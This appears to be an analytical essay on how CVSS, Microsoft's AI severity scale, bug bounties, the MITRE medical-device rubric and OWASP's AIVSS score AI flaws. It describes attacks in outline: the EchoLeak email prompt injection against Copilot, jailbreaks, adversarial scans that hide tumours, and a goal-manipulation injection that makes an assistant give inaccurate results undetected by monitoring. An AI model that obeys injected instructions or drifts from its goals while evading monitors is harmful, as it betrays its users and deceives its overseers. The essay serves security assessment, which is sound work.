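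FIRST explicitly counts attacks that use up processor time as affecting availability. Suppose an attacker sends prompts that make a language model write up to its maximum length. The impact is Low if other users get slower answers and High if they get none. If the operator's cloud service automatically adds servers, the only effect may be a large bill for the operator, in which case the availability impact is None and the score is 0.

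### Why a jailbreak may score zero

Suppose a user gets a public chatbot to explain how to make a toxin. The answer goes only to that user. Nobody else's data leaks, no stored record changes, and the chatbot keeps running for everyone. All the impact metrics are None, so the base score is 0 under both versions, even if the jailbreak is trivial and works every time.

The NVD wouldn't publish that score of zero. According to its *Vulnerability Metrics*, NVD analysts don't assess vectors with no impact, because a flaw that harms none of the three properties shouldn't have a CVE record.

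The definition of High integrity impact includes "a complete loss of protection". This more likely refers to protecting the system's data than to protecting people from what the system writes, because FIRST's example is an attacker who can modify any file the component protects. An analyst who finds a score of zero absurd could still argue that refusal training is a kind of protection and that the jailbreak defeated it, which would raise the score to 7.5.

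Mansour Bahar and Wazan argue that jailbreaks may have no traditional technical impact and are hard to classify as technical vulnerabilities. But all 16 jailbreaks in their study scored above zero, so the raters must have found some impact in each.

The problem does not arise if the jailbroken model can act on other people's data. If a user jailbreaks a company's AI agent and has it delete a colleague's files, those files lose integrity and availability in the ordinary sense.

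### What acts on a wrong label

A successful evasion attack makes a classifier produce false information, so it is easy to justify scoring some loss of integrity. The size of that loss depends on what people or machines do with the label. In a photo library, a wrong label puts a picture in the wrong album. In other systems, it can let someone open a bank account with a forged identity card, or cause a crane to start while someone is standing under it.

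Version 4.0 lets an analyst record such effects separately, as impacts on a subsequent system. The illustrative scores below use the online classifier's exploitability values, with every unlisted impact set to None. VI is the integrity impact on the vulnerable system, and SI is the integrity impact on a subsequent system.

| What happens after the wrong label | Values | v4.0 score |
|---|---|---|
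| A photo library files the picture wrongly | VI Low | 6.9 |
| A separate banking system opens an account | VI Low, SI High | 7.7 |
| A separate controller moves a crane, and the vendor sets the supplemental Safety metric to Present | VI Low, SI High | 7.7 |
| The same crane, after the site's operator sets SI to Safety in the environmental metrics | VI Low, SI Safety | 8.9 |

The bank and the crane get the same base score because the vendor's supplemental Safety value doesn't count towards it.

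The subsequent-system metrics also restore less of the severity score than they seem to. An analyst who carefully traces the harm to the banking system gets 7.7, while one who instead rates the classifier's own loss of integrity as High and lists no subsequent system gets 8.7. This is because version 4.0's lookup table ranks a High loss in the vulnerable system as more severe than the same loss in a subsequent system. Under version 3.1, setting Scope to Changed and integrity to High would give 8.6.

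FIRST treats a component that serves only one other system as part of that system, and this rule sometimes determines the integrity impact. If the crane's manufacturer built the classifier solely for the crane, the two are one vulnerable system, and the integrity impact should be scored High. The base score is then 8.7, and the operator's Safety value raises the score to 9.7.

FIRST reserves the environmental Safety value for flaws that affect the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system, so an analyst who rated both as None in the toxin example can't use it, no matter how dangerous the text is.

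### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the attack that hides instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot in an email, is a useful real case because Microsoft and the NVD agreed on how the attack works but not on what it harms. Aim Labs found the flaw, and Microsoft published the CVE record on 11 June 2025. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces both vectors. They share the opening AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N and then differ:

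- Microsoft: changed scope, High confidentiality impact, Low integrity impact and no availability impact, for a score of 9.3
- NVD: unchanged scope, High confidentiality impact and no other impact, for a score of 7.5

Both have an Exploitability of 3.887. For Microsoft's vector, the rest of the calculation is:

- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568
- Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717
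- Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

The NVD's vector, like the online classifier's, has one High impact and an unchanged scope, so it also scores 7.5. Changing only the scope would raise the NVD's score to 8.6, and changing only the integrity impact would raise it to 8.2.

The record gives no reason for either choice. Its one-sentence description covers only an attacker's ability to "disclose information over a network", and the NVD's values match a literal reading of it. Microsoft's Low integrity impact presumably reflects the attacker's influence over what Copilot does. That seems the better choice, since a user can't trust an assistant that is following an attacker's instructions.

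Scope is harder to decide, because it depends on whether the same mechanism controls access to both Copilot and the user's data. People can also use their mailboxes and document stores without Copilot, which suggests that these are separate from it. But the same Microsoft accounts control access to all of them, which supports the NVD's scoring.

Microsoft's own scoring has varied on this point. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows that Microsoft gave another Copilot injection flaw the same vector it had given EchoLeak four months earlier. In 2026, however, it set Scope to Unchanged for all three Copilot injection flaws compared earlier, and one of them, CVE-2026-26164, got the same vector that the NVD had given EchoLeak. A different kind of flaw, a missing authentication check described in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), also got that vector. If Microsoft had scored EchoLeak a year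 later, it might have agreed with the NVD.

CISA also revised its assessment of the technical impact, from "partial" on the day of publication to "total" by 14 June, according to Genevois Informatique.

#### EchoLeak under version 4.0

The record has no version 4.0 vector, so the following scores are only illustrative. They keep Network for Attack Vector, Low for Attack Complexity, and None for Attack Requirements and Privileges Required. The columns differ in whether the user's routine question to Copilot counts as Passive interaction. VC and SC are the confidentiality impacts on the vulnerable and subsequent systems.

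| Where the loss falls | Impacts | No interaction | Passive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot and the user's data are one system | VC High | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Copilot and separate data stores both lose confidentiality | VC High, VI Low, SC High | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Only the separate data stores lose confidentiality | VI Low, SC High | 7.7 | 6.3 |

The middle row with Passive interaction is the most convincing, because Copilot itself handled the stolen information and someone had to ask it a question. Its score of 8.3 assumes that neither system loses availability and that the data stores keep their integrity.

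Removing Microsoft's Low integrity impact, which added 0.7 points to its version 3.1 score, leaves every score in the last two rows unchanged. The system boundary matters much more. In version 3.1, a change of scope always raises the score of an otherwise identical vector. In version 4.0, a boundary between Copilot and the mailbox can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the analyst also counts a loss in Copilot.

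### Microsoft's severity scale for AI

Microsoft also rates flaws on its own scale of Critical, Important, Moderate and Low, and has written separate rules for AI. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) produced an early supplement for sorting reports about machine learning. In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI systems with three new categories of vulnerability. One, model manipulation, covered tampering with a model during training. Microsoft has since dropped that category, so poisoning no longer has its own.

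Microsoft now calls the document its *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. Under "inference manipulation", it covers prompt injection and "input perturbation", its name for evasion. The severity depends on what the attacker can do as a result:

- Stealing another user's data, or performing privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if the user doesn't have to do anything.
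- The same outcomes are Important if the user has to click or otherwise take part.
- Influencing the model's output has no severity listed beside it.

EchoLeak fits the Critical rating if asking a routine question doesn't count as interaction. The scale works less well for evasion. Microsoft's example of input perturbation is an altered image that a model misclassifies, but the misclassification alone doesn't let an attacker steal data or perform a privileged action. Microsoft therefore lists manipulated inference as a type of vulnerability but rates it only by its consequences, much as CVSS does.

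The other category, "inferential information disclosure", is more specific than CVSS. It applies only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence, and the severity depends on how sensitive the information is:

| What the attacker infers | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Unknown attributes of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
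| A copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |

Microsoft's ratings separate attacks that CVSS would score alike. Microsoft rates stealing a confidential model as Critical, whereas CVSS would normally score it no higher than 7.5 (High). But Microsoft can make this distinction only because it knows how sensitive its own data and models are. An outside analyst scoring another company's product often lacks that information.

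Microsoft covers harmful content in a third part of the document, which lists 11 areas of concern, including chemical and biological weapons, hate speech, self-harm, unfair treatment and inappropriate language. It classes reports in these areas as in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". Microsoft describes this as its approach "at this stage" and invites reports that could change it.

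### Jailbreaks in bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outside researchers who report flaws, so its rules show which failures a company will pay for. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* normally pays between $250 and $30,000. It typically pays nothing for content issues or for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Researchers can still report a content issue by choosing "AI derived harm" as the security impact. The top award listed for inference manipulation is $8,000, compared with $30,000 for code injection.

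In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for prompt injections that hijack another person's agent, but only if they work at least 50% of the time. This excludes an injection that works on 20% of independent tries, though an attacker with ten tries would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI treats jailbreaks differently depending on the harm, and they are out of scope for this program. OpenAI gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model use rude language or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine.

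OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, but it also runs a private programme that pays $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge. That is more than Microsoft's top listed award for any flaw in Copilot.

### Whether harmful content belongs in a security score

Google also keeps jailbreaks out of its AI bounty. SecurityWeek quotes Google's explanation that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", although the company still wants to hear about them. There are good reasons to keep jailbreaks out of CVSS too. The person who gets the harmful text is an authorised user, and any harm happens later, outside any computer system, if that person acts on it. How much harm the text adds also depends on what the person could have learned elsewhere. Security teams use CVSS to decide what to patch, and a customer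 usually can't patch a developer's model.

The opposing argument is that the harmful text is the main thing that goes wrong in a jailbreak. If CVSS scores that text zero and the vendor's own scale doesn't rate it, a toxin recipe and a string of swear words appear equally unimportant. 0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, avoids this by rating the severity of prompt injections from Low to High, including those that override safety mechanisms.

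Even if the loss of a safeguard counted as an integrity impact, a toxin recipe and swear words from the same jailbreak would both score 7.5, because no CVSS metric measures what the text enables someone to do. Intigriti, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, similarly considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings but wants customer-specific scoring for safety findings.

In mid-2026, Anthropic proposed a separate scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, after export controls had led to the temporary suspension of Claude Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on an industry-wide version. The draft scores a jailbreak on four factors:

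- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to attackers' existing tools, the level is 0 and the scoring stops.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a Java logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time would have been severe if no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that does the same today gets level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The score changes over time even though the model's behaviour is the same, so it couldn't be a CVSS base metric.

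The case for leaving harmful text out of CVSS is therefore stronger than the case for including it, but only if another system rates the harm. Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks, and the major developers have not agreed on a severity scale for most of the other content on Microsoft's list, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm.

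## The MITRE rubric for medical devices

Hospitals faced harms that CVSS barely covers long before anyone scored a jailbreak. An infusion pump, for example, delivers a drug at a set rate and checks each dose against a library of minimum and maximum values. An attacker who raises one maximum changes only one number, and the pump keeps running. But if a nurse then mistypes a dose that the old maximum would have caught, the pump gives no warning, and the patient may get an overdose.

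Under version 3, an analyst can rate that change as a High loss of integrity, since even a small change qualifies if it has a direct, serious consequence. But nothing prompts the analyst to think about the nurse. In *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, Coley and Chase (2019) attribute this to the standard's origins in office IT. The CVSS guidance and examples don't lead analysts to consider how a device's clinical function could fail or how that would affect patients. Coley and Chase wrote the rubric at MITRE under contract to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with a working group of manufacturers, hospitals, and security and safety experts.

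The rubric does not change the CVSS metrics, weights or formula. Analysts determine the value of each metric by answering a series of questions, which Coley and Chase also drew as flow charts. If several answers are valid, the analyst chooses the worst case. "Unknown" is always an option, and in the base metrics it gets the most severe value still possible at that point. Coley and Chase recommend scoring in a group whose members together understand security, the device's engineering, patients' health, hospital practice and IT integration.

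### From questions to metric values

For Attack Vector, the opening question is whether the attacker can use any network or communication protocol. The later questions sort the cases as follows:

- Internet protocols such as TCP/IP give Network, even if the traffic never leaves the hospital.
- Other wired connections give Adjacent.
- Other wireless connections give Adjacent if their range is more than about 10 feet, and Local if it is less.
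- If the attacker uses no protocol, the value is Physical for attacks that need contact with the device and Local for the rest.

The 10-foot rule departs from the standard. FIRST classifies Bluetooth as Adjacent, but Coley and Chase classify Bluetooth Low Energy as Local because they presume that someone so close to the patient has permission to be there. This lowers the score for a full compromise from 8.8 to 8.4.

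Attack Complexity depends only on whether the attacker can exploit the flaw at will. The rubric's explanations conflict for attacks that succeed only some of the time. The value is Low if the attacker can make repeated attempts with minimal effort, but High if the attacker must repeat steps that each have "a low or unpredictable chance of success". A script that sends the same prompt injection 459 times fits both descriptions, although the worst-case rule favours Low.

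Analysts must also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the device, including its code and any default passwords. This would presumably include model weights stored in the device, so an attack that needs them could still be rated Low for Attack Complexity, whereas under CVSS alone, private weights are a reason to choose High.

To score the impact metrics, analysts answer 18 questions, three for each of six categories of data and functions. The questions ask whether the attacker could read the data, change or delete it, or make it inaccessible. The table summarizes the rules for changes and deletions.

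| Category | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and health information | The attacker can assign it to another person or delete details | The patient's identity and records stay intact |
| Diagnosis or monitoring | Specific details, such as lab results | Only summaries or metadata, such as timestamps |
| Delivery of therapy | The attacker can change, prevent or significantly delay treatment | Minor delays with no clinical importance |
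| Clinical workflow | Private details about workflow or staff | Details that aren't private |
| System and account data | Data critical to the system, such as passwords | Data that affects only limited functions |
| Other critical data | No fixed rule | No fixed rule |

The most severe of the six answers becomes the value of the metric, and Unknown counts as High. Thirteen of the 18 questions also have a PIPS ("Potential Impact to Patient Safety") flag, which doesn't change the score. If the answer to a flagged question suggests a danger to patients, the manufacturer may need a separate hazard analysis to decide whether to report the flaw to FDA.

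### The extended vector

Reducing six answers to one value hides most of what the analyst found. Suppose one flaw exposes a single patient's record and another lets an attacker falsify a heart monitor's readings. Both impacts are High, the first because Coley and Chase allow no Low value for reading personal health data. Both flaws score 7.5 with the online classifier's exploitability values.

The rubric's extended vector distinguishes the leaked record from the false reading. It uses the syntax of a CVSS vector, but its codes begin with X and record the answers to individual questions. XCP stands for the confidentiality of personal data, and XID for the integrity of diagnosis or monitoring data. The leaked record is therefore coded XCP:H and the false reading XID:H, and only the false reading has a safety flag.

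Some codes record facts that the score does not include. XCPM records whether a leak could affect many patients, such as 500 or more, which may trigger breach notification laws. XAVPA records whether someone with physical access to a device could attack it through its normal controls, such as a touch screen, or would have to break into the case.

Readers can also use the codes to see when a high score comes from missing information. An analyst who answers Unknown to every base question gets 10.0, the same score as the worst possible flaw, but the extended vector marks those answers with U's.

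### FDA's qualification and the pilots

FDA announced on 20 October 2020 that it had qualified the rubric as a Medical Device Development Tool, according to Chase and Coley's web page *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*. Qualification means that FDA accepts the tool's measurements as scientifically plausible within a stated context of use. FDA announced at the same time that it recognized CVSS version 3.0, in *New Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Qualification for Cybersecurity*.

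The qualification covers only version 0.12.04 of the rubric, used with CVSS version 3.0 (which has the same base formula as 3.1), for urgent disclosures about devices already on the market. Anyone who publishes a score must publish the vector with it. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* advises against relying on the rubric for premarket review or for attacks that chain several flaws.

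MITRE's evidence came from two pilots with four manufacturers, whose products included infusion pumps, heart implants, dialysis machines and radiological imaging devices. Their teams used the rubric on seven real flaws and seven theoretical ones. FDA's summary compares the original and new scores for six flaws that the manufacturers had scored before:

| Original score | Score with the rubric |
|---|---|
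| 4.9 (Medium) | 2.4 (Low) |
| 9.9 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) |
| 9.9 (Critical) | 10 (Critical) |
| 8.8 (High) | 7.6 (High) |
| 5.3 (Medium) | 8.0 (High) |
| 7.6 (High) | 6.8 (Medium) |

Three of the six moved to a different severity band, two down and one up. The claim that about half of the rankings changed is correct, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12% to 88%, even if they were a random sample. All the theoretical flaws that the infusion pump makers scored both with and without the rubric stayed in the same band.

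FDA's table also contains errors. The vector printed beside the score of 10 gives 9.9. FDA says that where the band stayed the same, the two vectors were identical or differed in one impact metric, but only one of the three printed pairs fits.

The participants felt that the rubric's scores reflected severity more accurately in every case, but nobody checked the scores against an independent measure of harm. The FDA's conclusion that the rubric improves accuracy therefore depends on the opinions of the people who had just used it.

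The evidence on consistency is weaker still. In the second pilot, pairs of teams from the same manufacturer scored three flaws independently. Each pair agreed on the band and, according to FDA, differed in one metric. (For one flaw the printed vectors are identical but the scores are 7.5 and 8.3. A score of 8.3 would follow if one team had set Scope to Changed.)

FDA compares this with how the NVD and ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, had scored medical device flaws. Their vectors were identical about 37% of the time and differed in one metric about 26% of the time. At those rates, raters without the rubric would have about a 25% chance of differing in at most one metric three times in a row. The pilot teams also had the advantage of knowing their own products. A fair test would have had similar teams score the same flaws without the rubric.

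Participants found the rubric more complicated than CVSS alone but thought it helped them reach agreement. FDA called the data "thin" but concluded that the benefits of qualifying the rubric greatly outweighed the risks. That decision is reasonable for a tool that structures discussion, but it isn't strong evidence that the resulting scores are right.

### Version 4.0 and current FDA guidance

MITRE does not appear to have published an edition of the rubric for CVSS version 4.0. Writing one would require changing its questions as well as its labels. Version 4.0 has no Scope metric, yet FDA attributed both downward changes in the pilots to rethinking scope. The rubric also has no question about Attack Requirements and none that distinguishes Passive from Active user interaction, both of which version 4.0 scores.

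FDA gives CVSS a limited role. In its 2016 guidance on devices already on the market, FDA names CVSS version 3.0 as one example of a tool for assessing exploitability, and advises manufacturers to consider carefully how such tools weight their factors. Manufacturers assess the severity of patient harm separately, for example on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic (death). They can then combine the two assessments in a matrix to decide whether the risk is controlled.

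This separation keeps a general impact score from obscuring patient harm. But FDA's list of CVSS factors for assessing exploitability includes the three impact metrics. A manufacturer that uses the whole CVSS score for exploitability may therefore count some of the same harm twice.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the current guidance on premarket submissions, does not prescribe a scoring system in its section on risk assessment. Manufacturers should explain the scoring method they used, and FDA refers them to the 2016 guidance for more on exploitability. They should assess how easily someone could exploit a flaw rather than how likely an attack is, because FDA considers it impossible to estimate that likelihood from past incidents or modelling.

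### An invented case: altered scans

The following case and its numbers are invented. A hospital uses software with a trained model to look for lung tumours in CT scans. The software fetches each new scan from the hospital's image archive, and its findings automatically set the order in which radiologists read the scans. Someone with an ordinary archive account alters scans in ways too slight for a radiologist to notice. The model then misses tumours it would otherwise have found, and those scans go to the bottom of the list. The attack works on 30% of scans that show a tumour.

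The analyst first has to decide where the flaw is. Coley and Chase tell analysts to focus on the root cause and not on one particular attack. The root cause could be the archive, since it lets an ordinary user change scans, and that user could also do harm without the model by swapping two patients' images. But a radiologist might notice a swap. The model's sensitivity to tiny changes gives the attacker a less visible way to delay a diagnosis, so it is reasonable to score the reading software as the vulnerable component:

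| Question | Answer | Metric value |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker use a network protocol, and is it an internet protocol? | XAVN:Y, XAVT:Y | Attack Vector: Network |
| Can the attacker exploit the flaw at will? | XACL:Y | Attack Complexity: Low |
| The software has logins with different privileges. Must the attacker have one? | XPRL:Y, XPRZ:N | Privileges Required: None |
| Must another person act? | XUI:N | User Interaction: None |
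| Can the attacker affect a component under a different authority? | XS:N | Scope: Unchanged |
| Can the attacker change diagnosis data, or delay therapy? | XID:H, XIT:H | Integrity: High |

The attacker can already read the scans, and the software keeps running, so confidentiality and availability are both rated None. The vector and the score of 7.5 are the same as for the online classifier with a High loss of integrity, so changing any one answer has the same effect on the score. The rubric adds no points for the missed tumour, but it gives a specific reason for choosing High for integrity and flags the flaw for a hazard analysis.

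Several of these answers are debatable. The attacker has an account on the archive, but the rubric counts only the logins that the device itself offers. If the manufacturer sold the archive and the reading software as one product, Privileges Required would be Low.

User Interaction depends on who acts on the output. In one of Coley and Chase's examples, an altered drug library takes effect only after a clinician approves it, which counts as interaction. By analogy, the answer would change if a radiologist had to approve the model's finding before it affected the reading order.

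The guidance on scope conflicts. Coley and Chase list a Changed scope for attacks that reach other systems whose essential performance depends on the vulnerable component's information. The hospital's reading list might qualify. But they also describe a home monitor that sends a patient's data to a hospital. If an attacker makes it send false data, they treat the scope as Unchanged because only the monitor is affected. The reading software is more like the monitor.

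When integrity is rated High, the score can range from 4.8 to 8.6, depending on how the analyst answers the debatable questions. A single answer of Unknown can have a larger effect. If the manufacturer doesn't know whether altered scans could also stop the software from delivering findings, availability becomes High and the score rises from 7.5 to 9.1.

The hospital can account for patient harm in the score through the environmental metrics. Under the rubric, the integrity requirement is High if a loss of integrity is likely to delay therapy with catastrophic results. CVSS 3.0 then multiplies the integrity weight by 1.5, which raises the score from 7.5 to 9.3. However, the requirement is also High if the risk to the hospital's finances or reputation is catastrophic, so the score would be 9.3 even if the only risk were to its reputation.

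#### How often the attack works, and for whom

The extended vector has no field for the 30% success rate. The closest code, XACL, allows only yes, no or unknown. The vector is therefore the same for an attacker targeting one patient, who has a 70% chance of failing, and for one who alters 200 scans that show tumours, which would cause about 60 missed findings.

The rubric also has no question about which patients are vulnerable. The 30% could be spread evenly, or it could consist mostly of patients with small tumours or scans from one type of scanner. Coley and Chase do list the number of affected patients as a gap in CVSS, with levels from one patient per device to all patients in all hospitals. These levels would show how many patients an attack could reach, but not the share for whom it would work.

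A model's accuracy in normal use doesn't show how well it will perform under attack. A model that rarely misses tumours may miss far more when someone alters the scans. The FDA warns that a fault may seem acceptable because it occurs only sporadically, until an attacker learns to trigger it continuously. The FDA also wants manufacturers to describe, in diagrams and text, how their systems would withstand attacks that could harm many patients at once. Diagrams and text can give more detail about affected groups than a CVSS vector can.

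FDA's approach to fixes also suits trained models better than a list of patched versions does. Under the 2016 guidance, a manufacturer can address a flaw without patching it if other controls reduce the risk of patient harm to an acceptable level. In this case, the archive could add a digital signature to each scan on arrival, so that the software could reject altered ones. The model would be just as easy to fool, but this attacker could no longer exploit it.

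### Better guidance or new metrics

The pilots offer some evidence that better guidance can help more than new metrics. In one case, the manufacturer's team had originally looked only at the researcher's claims. The score rose from 5.3 to 8.0 when the rubric's questions led the team to consider effects that only it knew about, which the existing metrics could already express. The rubric also has the most questions about the three impact metrics, on which the NVD and ICS-CERT agreed least often (66% to 74% of the time, compared with 95% for User Interaction).

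Guidance could settle some disputes about AI in the same way. An agreed rule on whether asking an assistant for a summary counts as user interaction would remove a 1.1-point uncertainty from EchoLeak's score. Questions about who acts on a model's output, and what harm follows, would also apply well in other fields. A crane operator and a bank would need different categories of data but could use the same method. Casey Ellis of the disclosure platform Bugcrowd similarly told Uchill, in *FDA vulnerability grading system proves all risk not created equal*, that every industry needs a common language for researchers and companies to discuss risk.

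Guidance also has drawbacks. Slides from a 2019 FDA workshop list manufacturers' concerns, including how much time a tailored tool would take and whether it would offer more precision than accuracy. Separate scoring rules can also make scores harder to compare, as when a Bluetooth flaw gets a lower score under the rubric than under FIRST's definitions.

More fundamentally, guidance can't help an analyst choose the right value if the metric doesn't have one. Coley and Chase ran into this limit when they wanted to consider the number of patients and Collateral Damage Potential, a version 2 metric for losses such as deaths and property damage that version 3 had dropped. The working group could write better questions, but returning injuries to the score required a change to the standard. A column in the trade magazine MPO notes that version 4.0 restored the metric under a new name, presumably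 Safety.

Attack success rates pose a similar problem, which the extended vector could partly solve. New X codes could record the rates and the share of patients for whom an attack ever works. CVSS scores would stay comparable, and hospitals would get the information they need to judge the risk. However, a team that sorts flaws by score alone would not see this information.

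## The OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System

The MITRE rubric keeps the CVSS formula but changes how analysts choose its input values. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds points to a finished CVSS v4.0 score based on what the affected AI agent can do. OWASP's working definition of an agent is an AI system that pursues goals autonomously, plans, and acts through external tools.

Huang (2026), who leads the project, announced the current version, 0.8, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP planned to release version 1.0 in 2026, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), but it does not appear to have released anything after 0.8.

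OWASP's premise is that an agent's autonomy, tools and memory amplify an ordinary technical flaw. It gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which it considers dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor by itself.

This is plausible, since a jailbroken agent can do damage that a jailbroken chatbot can't. OWASP's separate list of risks for language models similarly raised "excessive agency" from sixth place to third in its 2026 edition, as Constantin reports in *The hardest AI security problems* (2026).

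### The ten factors and the formula

An analyst first scores the flaw under CVSS v4.0. OWASP doesn't accept version 3.1 scores, partly because version 4.0 rates subsequent systems separately and an agent can often reach many of them. Some existing records would therefore need rescoring, including the one for EchoLeak.

The analyst then rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The table condenses OWASP's rubric.

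| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud administration |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and retrieval | Natural language directly drives planning and tools |
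| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Behaves the same way every time | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
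| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between roles | Takes on roles freely or crosses between customers' accounts |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can update its own prompts or settings | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The sum of the ten ratings goes into the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), which is the uplift:

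$$\text{AARS} = (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{\text{factor sum}}{10} \times \text{threat multiplier}$$

$$\text{AIVSS} = (\text{CVSS} + \text{AARS}) \times \text{mitigation factor}$$

The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum, and the factors determine how much of that gap to add to the score.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, close to the maximum, because prompt injections are usually written in plain language and attackers' own AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. Evidence of real attacks raises a score that used the default by at most 0.3 points.

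The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation (the default), 0.83 for partial, and 0.67 for strong. A strong mitigation must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable in real operation. The analyst rounds the result to the nearest tenth and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

### From 2.1 to 7.1

OWASP's most striking example concerns goal manipulation. An attacker uses prompt injection to shift the goal of a long-running online assistant a little at a time, until the assistant gives inaccurate results without setting off any monitoring. OWASP chooses High attack complexity, Active user interaction, and Low losses of confidentiality and integrity, for a CVSS score of 2.1. It then rates the factors:

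- 1 for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification
- 0.5 for autonomy
- 0 for tools, identity and multi-agent interaction

The factor sum is 6.5, and the rest is short:

- AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.981
- AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.981) × 1.00 = 7.081, which rounds to 7.1

The uplift raises the flaw from Low to High and accounts for more than two-thirds of its score. If the attack were only theoretical, the threat multiplier of 0.50 would lower the score to 4.7 (Medium).

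The starting score of 2.1 depends on a mistake. OWASP sets user interaction to Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", but the CVSS metric covers only people other than the attacker. If nobody else has to take part, the value is None and the CVSS score is 6.3, which AIVSS raises to 8.6. The final rating is still High, but the starting rating is Medium and AIVSS adds 2.3 points instead of 5.0.

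Changing a single rating can also change the result. OWASP rates self-modification at 1 because the assistant updates its own goal. The rubric gives 0.5 to an agent that can change only its own prompts or settings, which seems to describe the assistant at least as well. A rating of 0.5 would lower OWASP's score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the severity from High to Medium.

### The official examples and the earlier formula

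OWASP scores one example for each of its ten core risks for agents, using the default multipliers for all of them. The last column of the table shows the scores the same inputs would produce under the version 0.5 formula.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS v0.8 | Same inputs, v0.5 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of an orchestrating agent | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
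| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Interaction with a critical system | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Untraceable actions | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

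TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) dates version 0.5, a draft, to 30 July 2025. In that version AARS was the factor sum itself, and the formula averaged it with the CVSS score. Aviv and colleagues, who used version 0.5 for their study of Google's payment protocol, give the formula as

$$\text{AIVSS} = \frac{\text{CVSS} + \text{factor sum}}{2} \times \text{threat multiplier} \times \text{mitigation factor}$$

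Nine of the ten factors they list match those in version 0.8. The tenth, goal-driven planning, has given way to natural language.

An obvious defect of averaging is that it can make a severe flaw look less severe in an AI agent than in ordinary software. This happens when the agent's factor sum is lower than the flaw's CVSS score. Aviv and colleagues scored a threat called mandate replay, in which an agent reuses a valid payment authorisation. It has a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0 when a single agent is involved, and averaging lowers its score to 6.3.

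Version 0.8 fixes this, because the uplift can never be negative. Mandate replay would now score 9.3. But the new formula raises nearly every score. With the inputs in the table, the old formula gives one Critical score, six High and three Medium, while the new one gives seven Critical and three High. All ten new scores fall between 7.1 and 10.0, although the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4.

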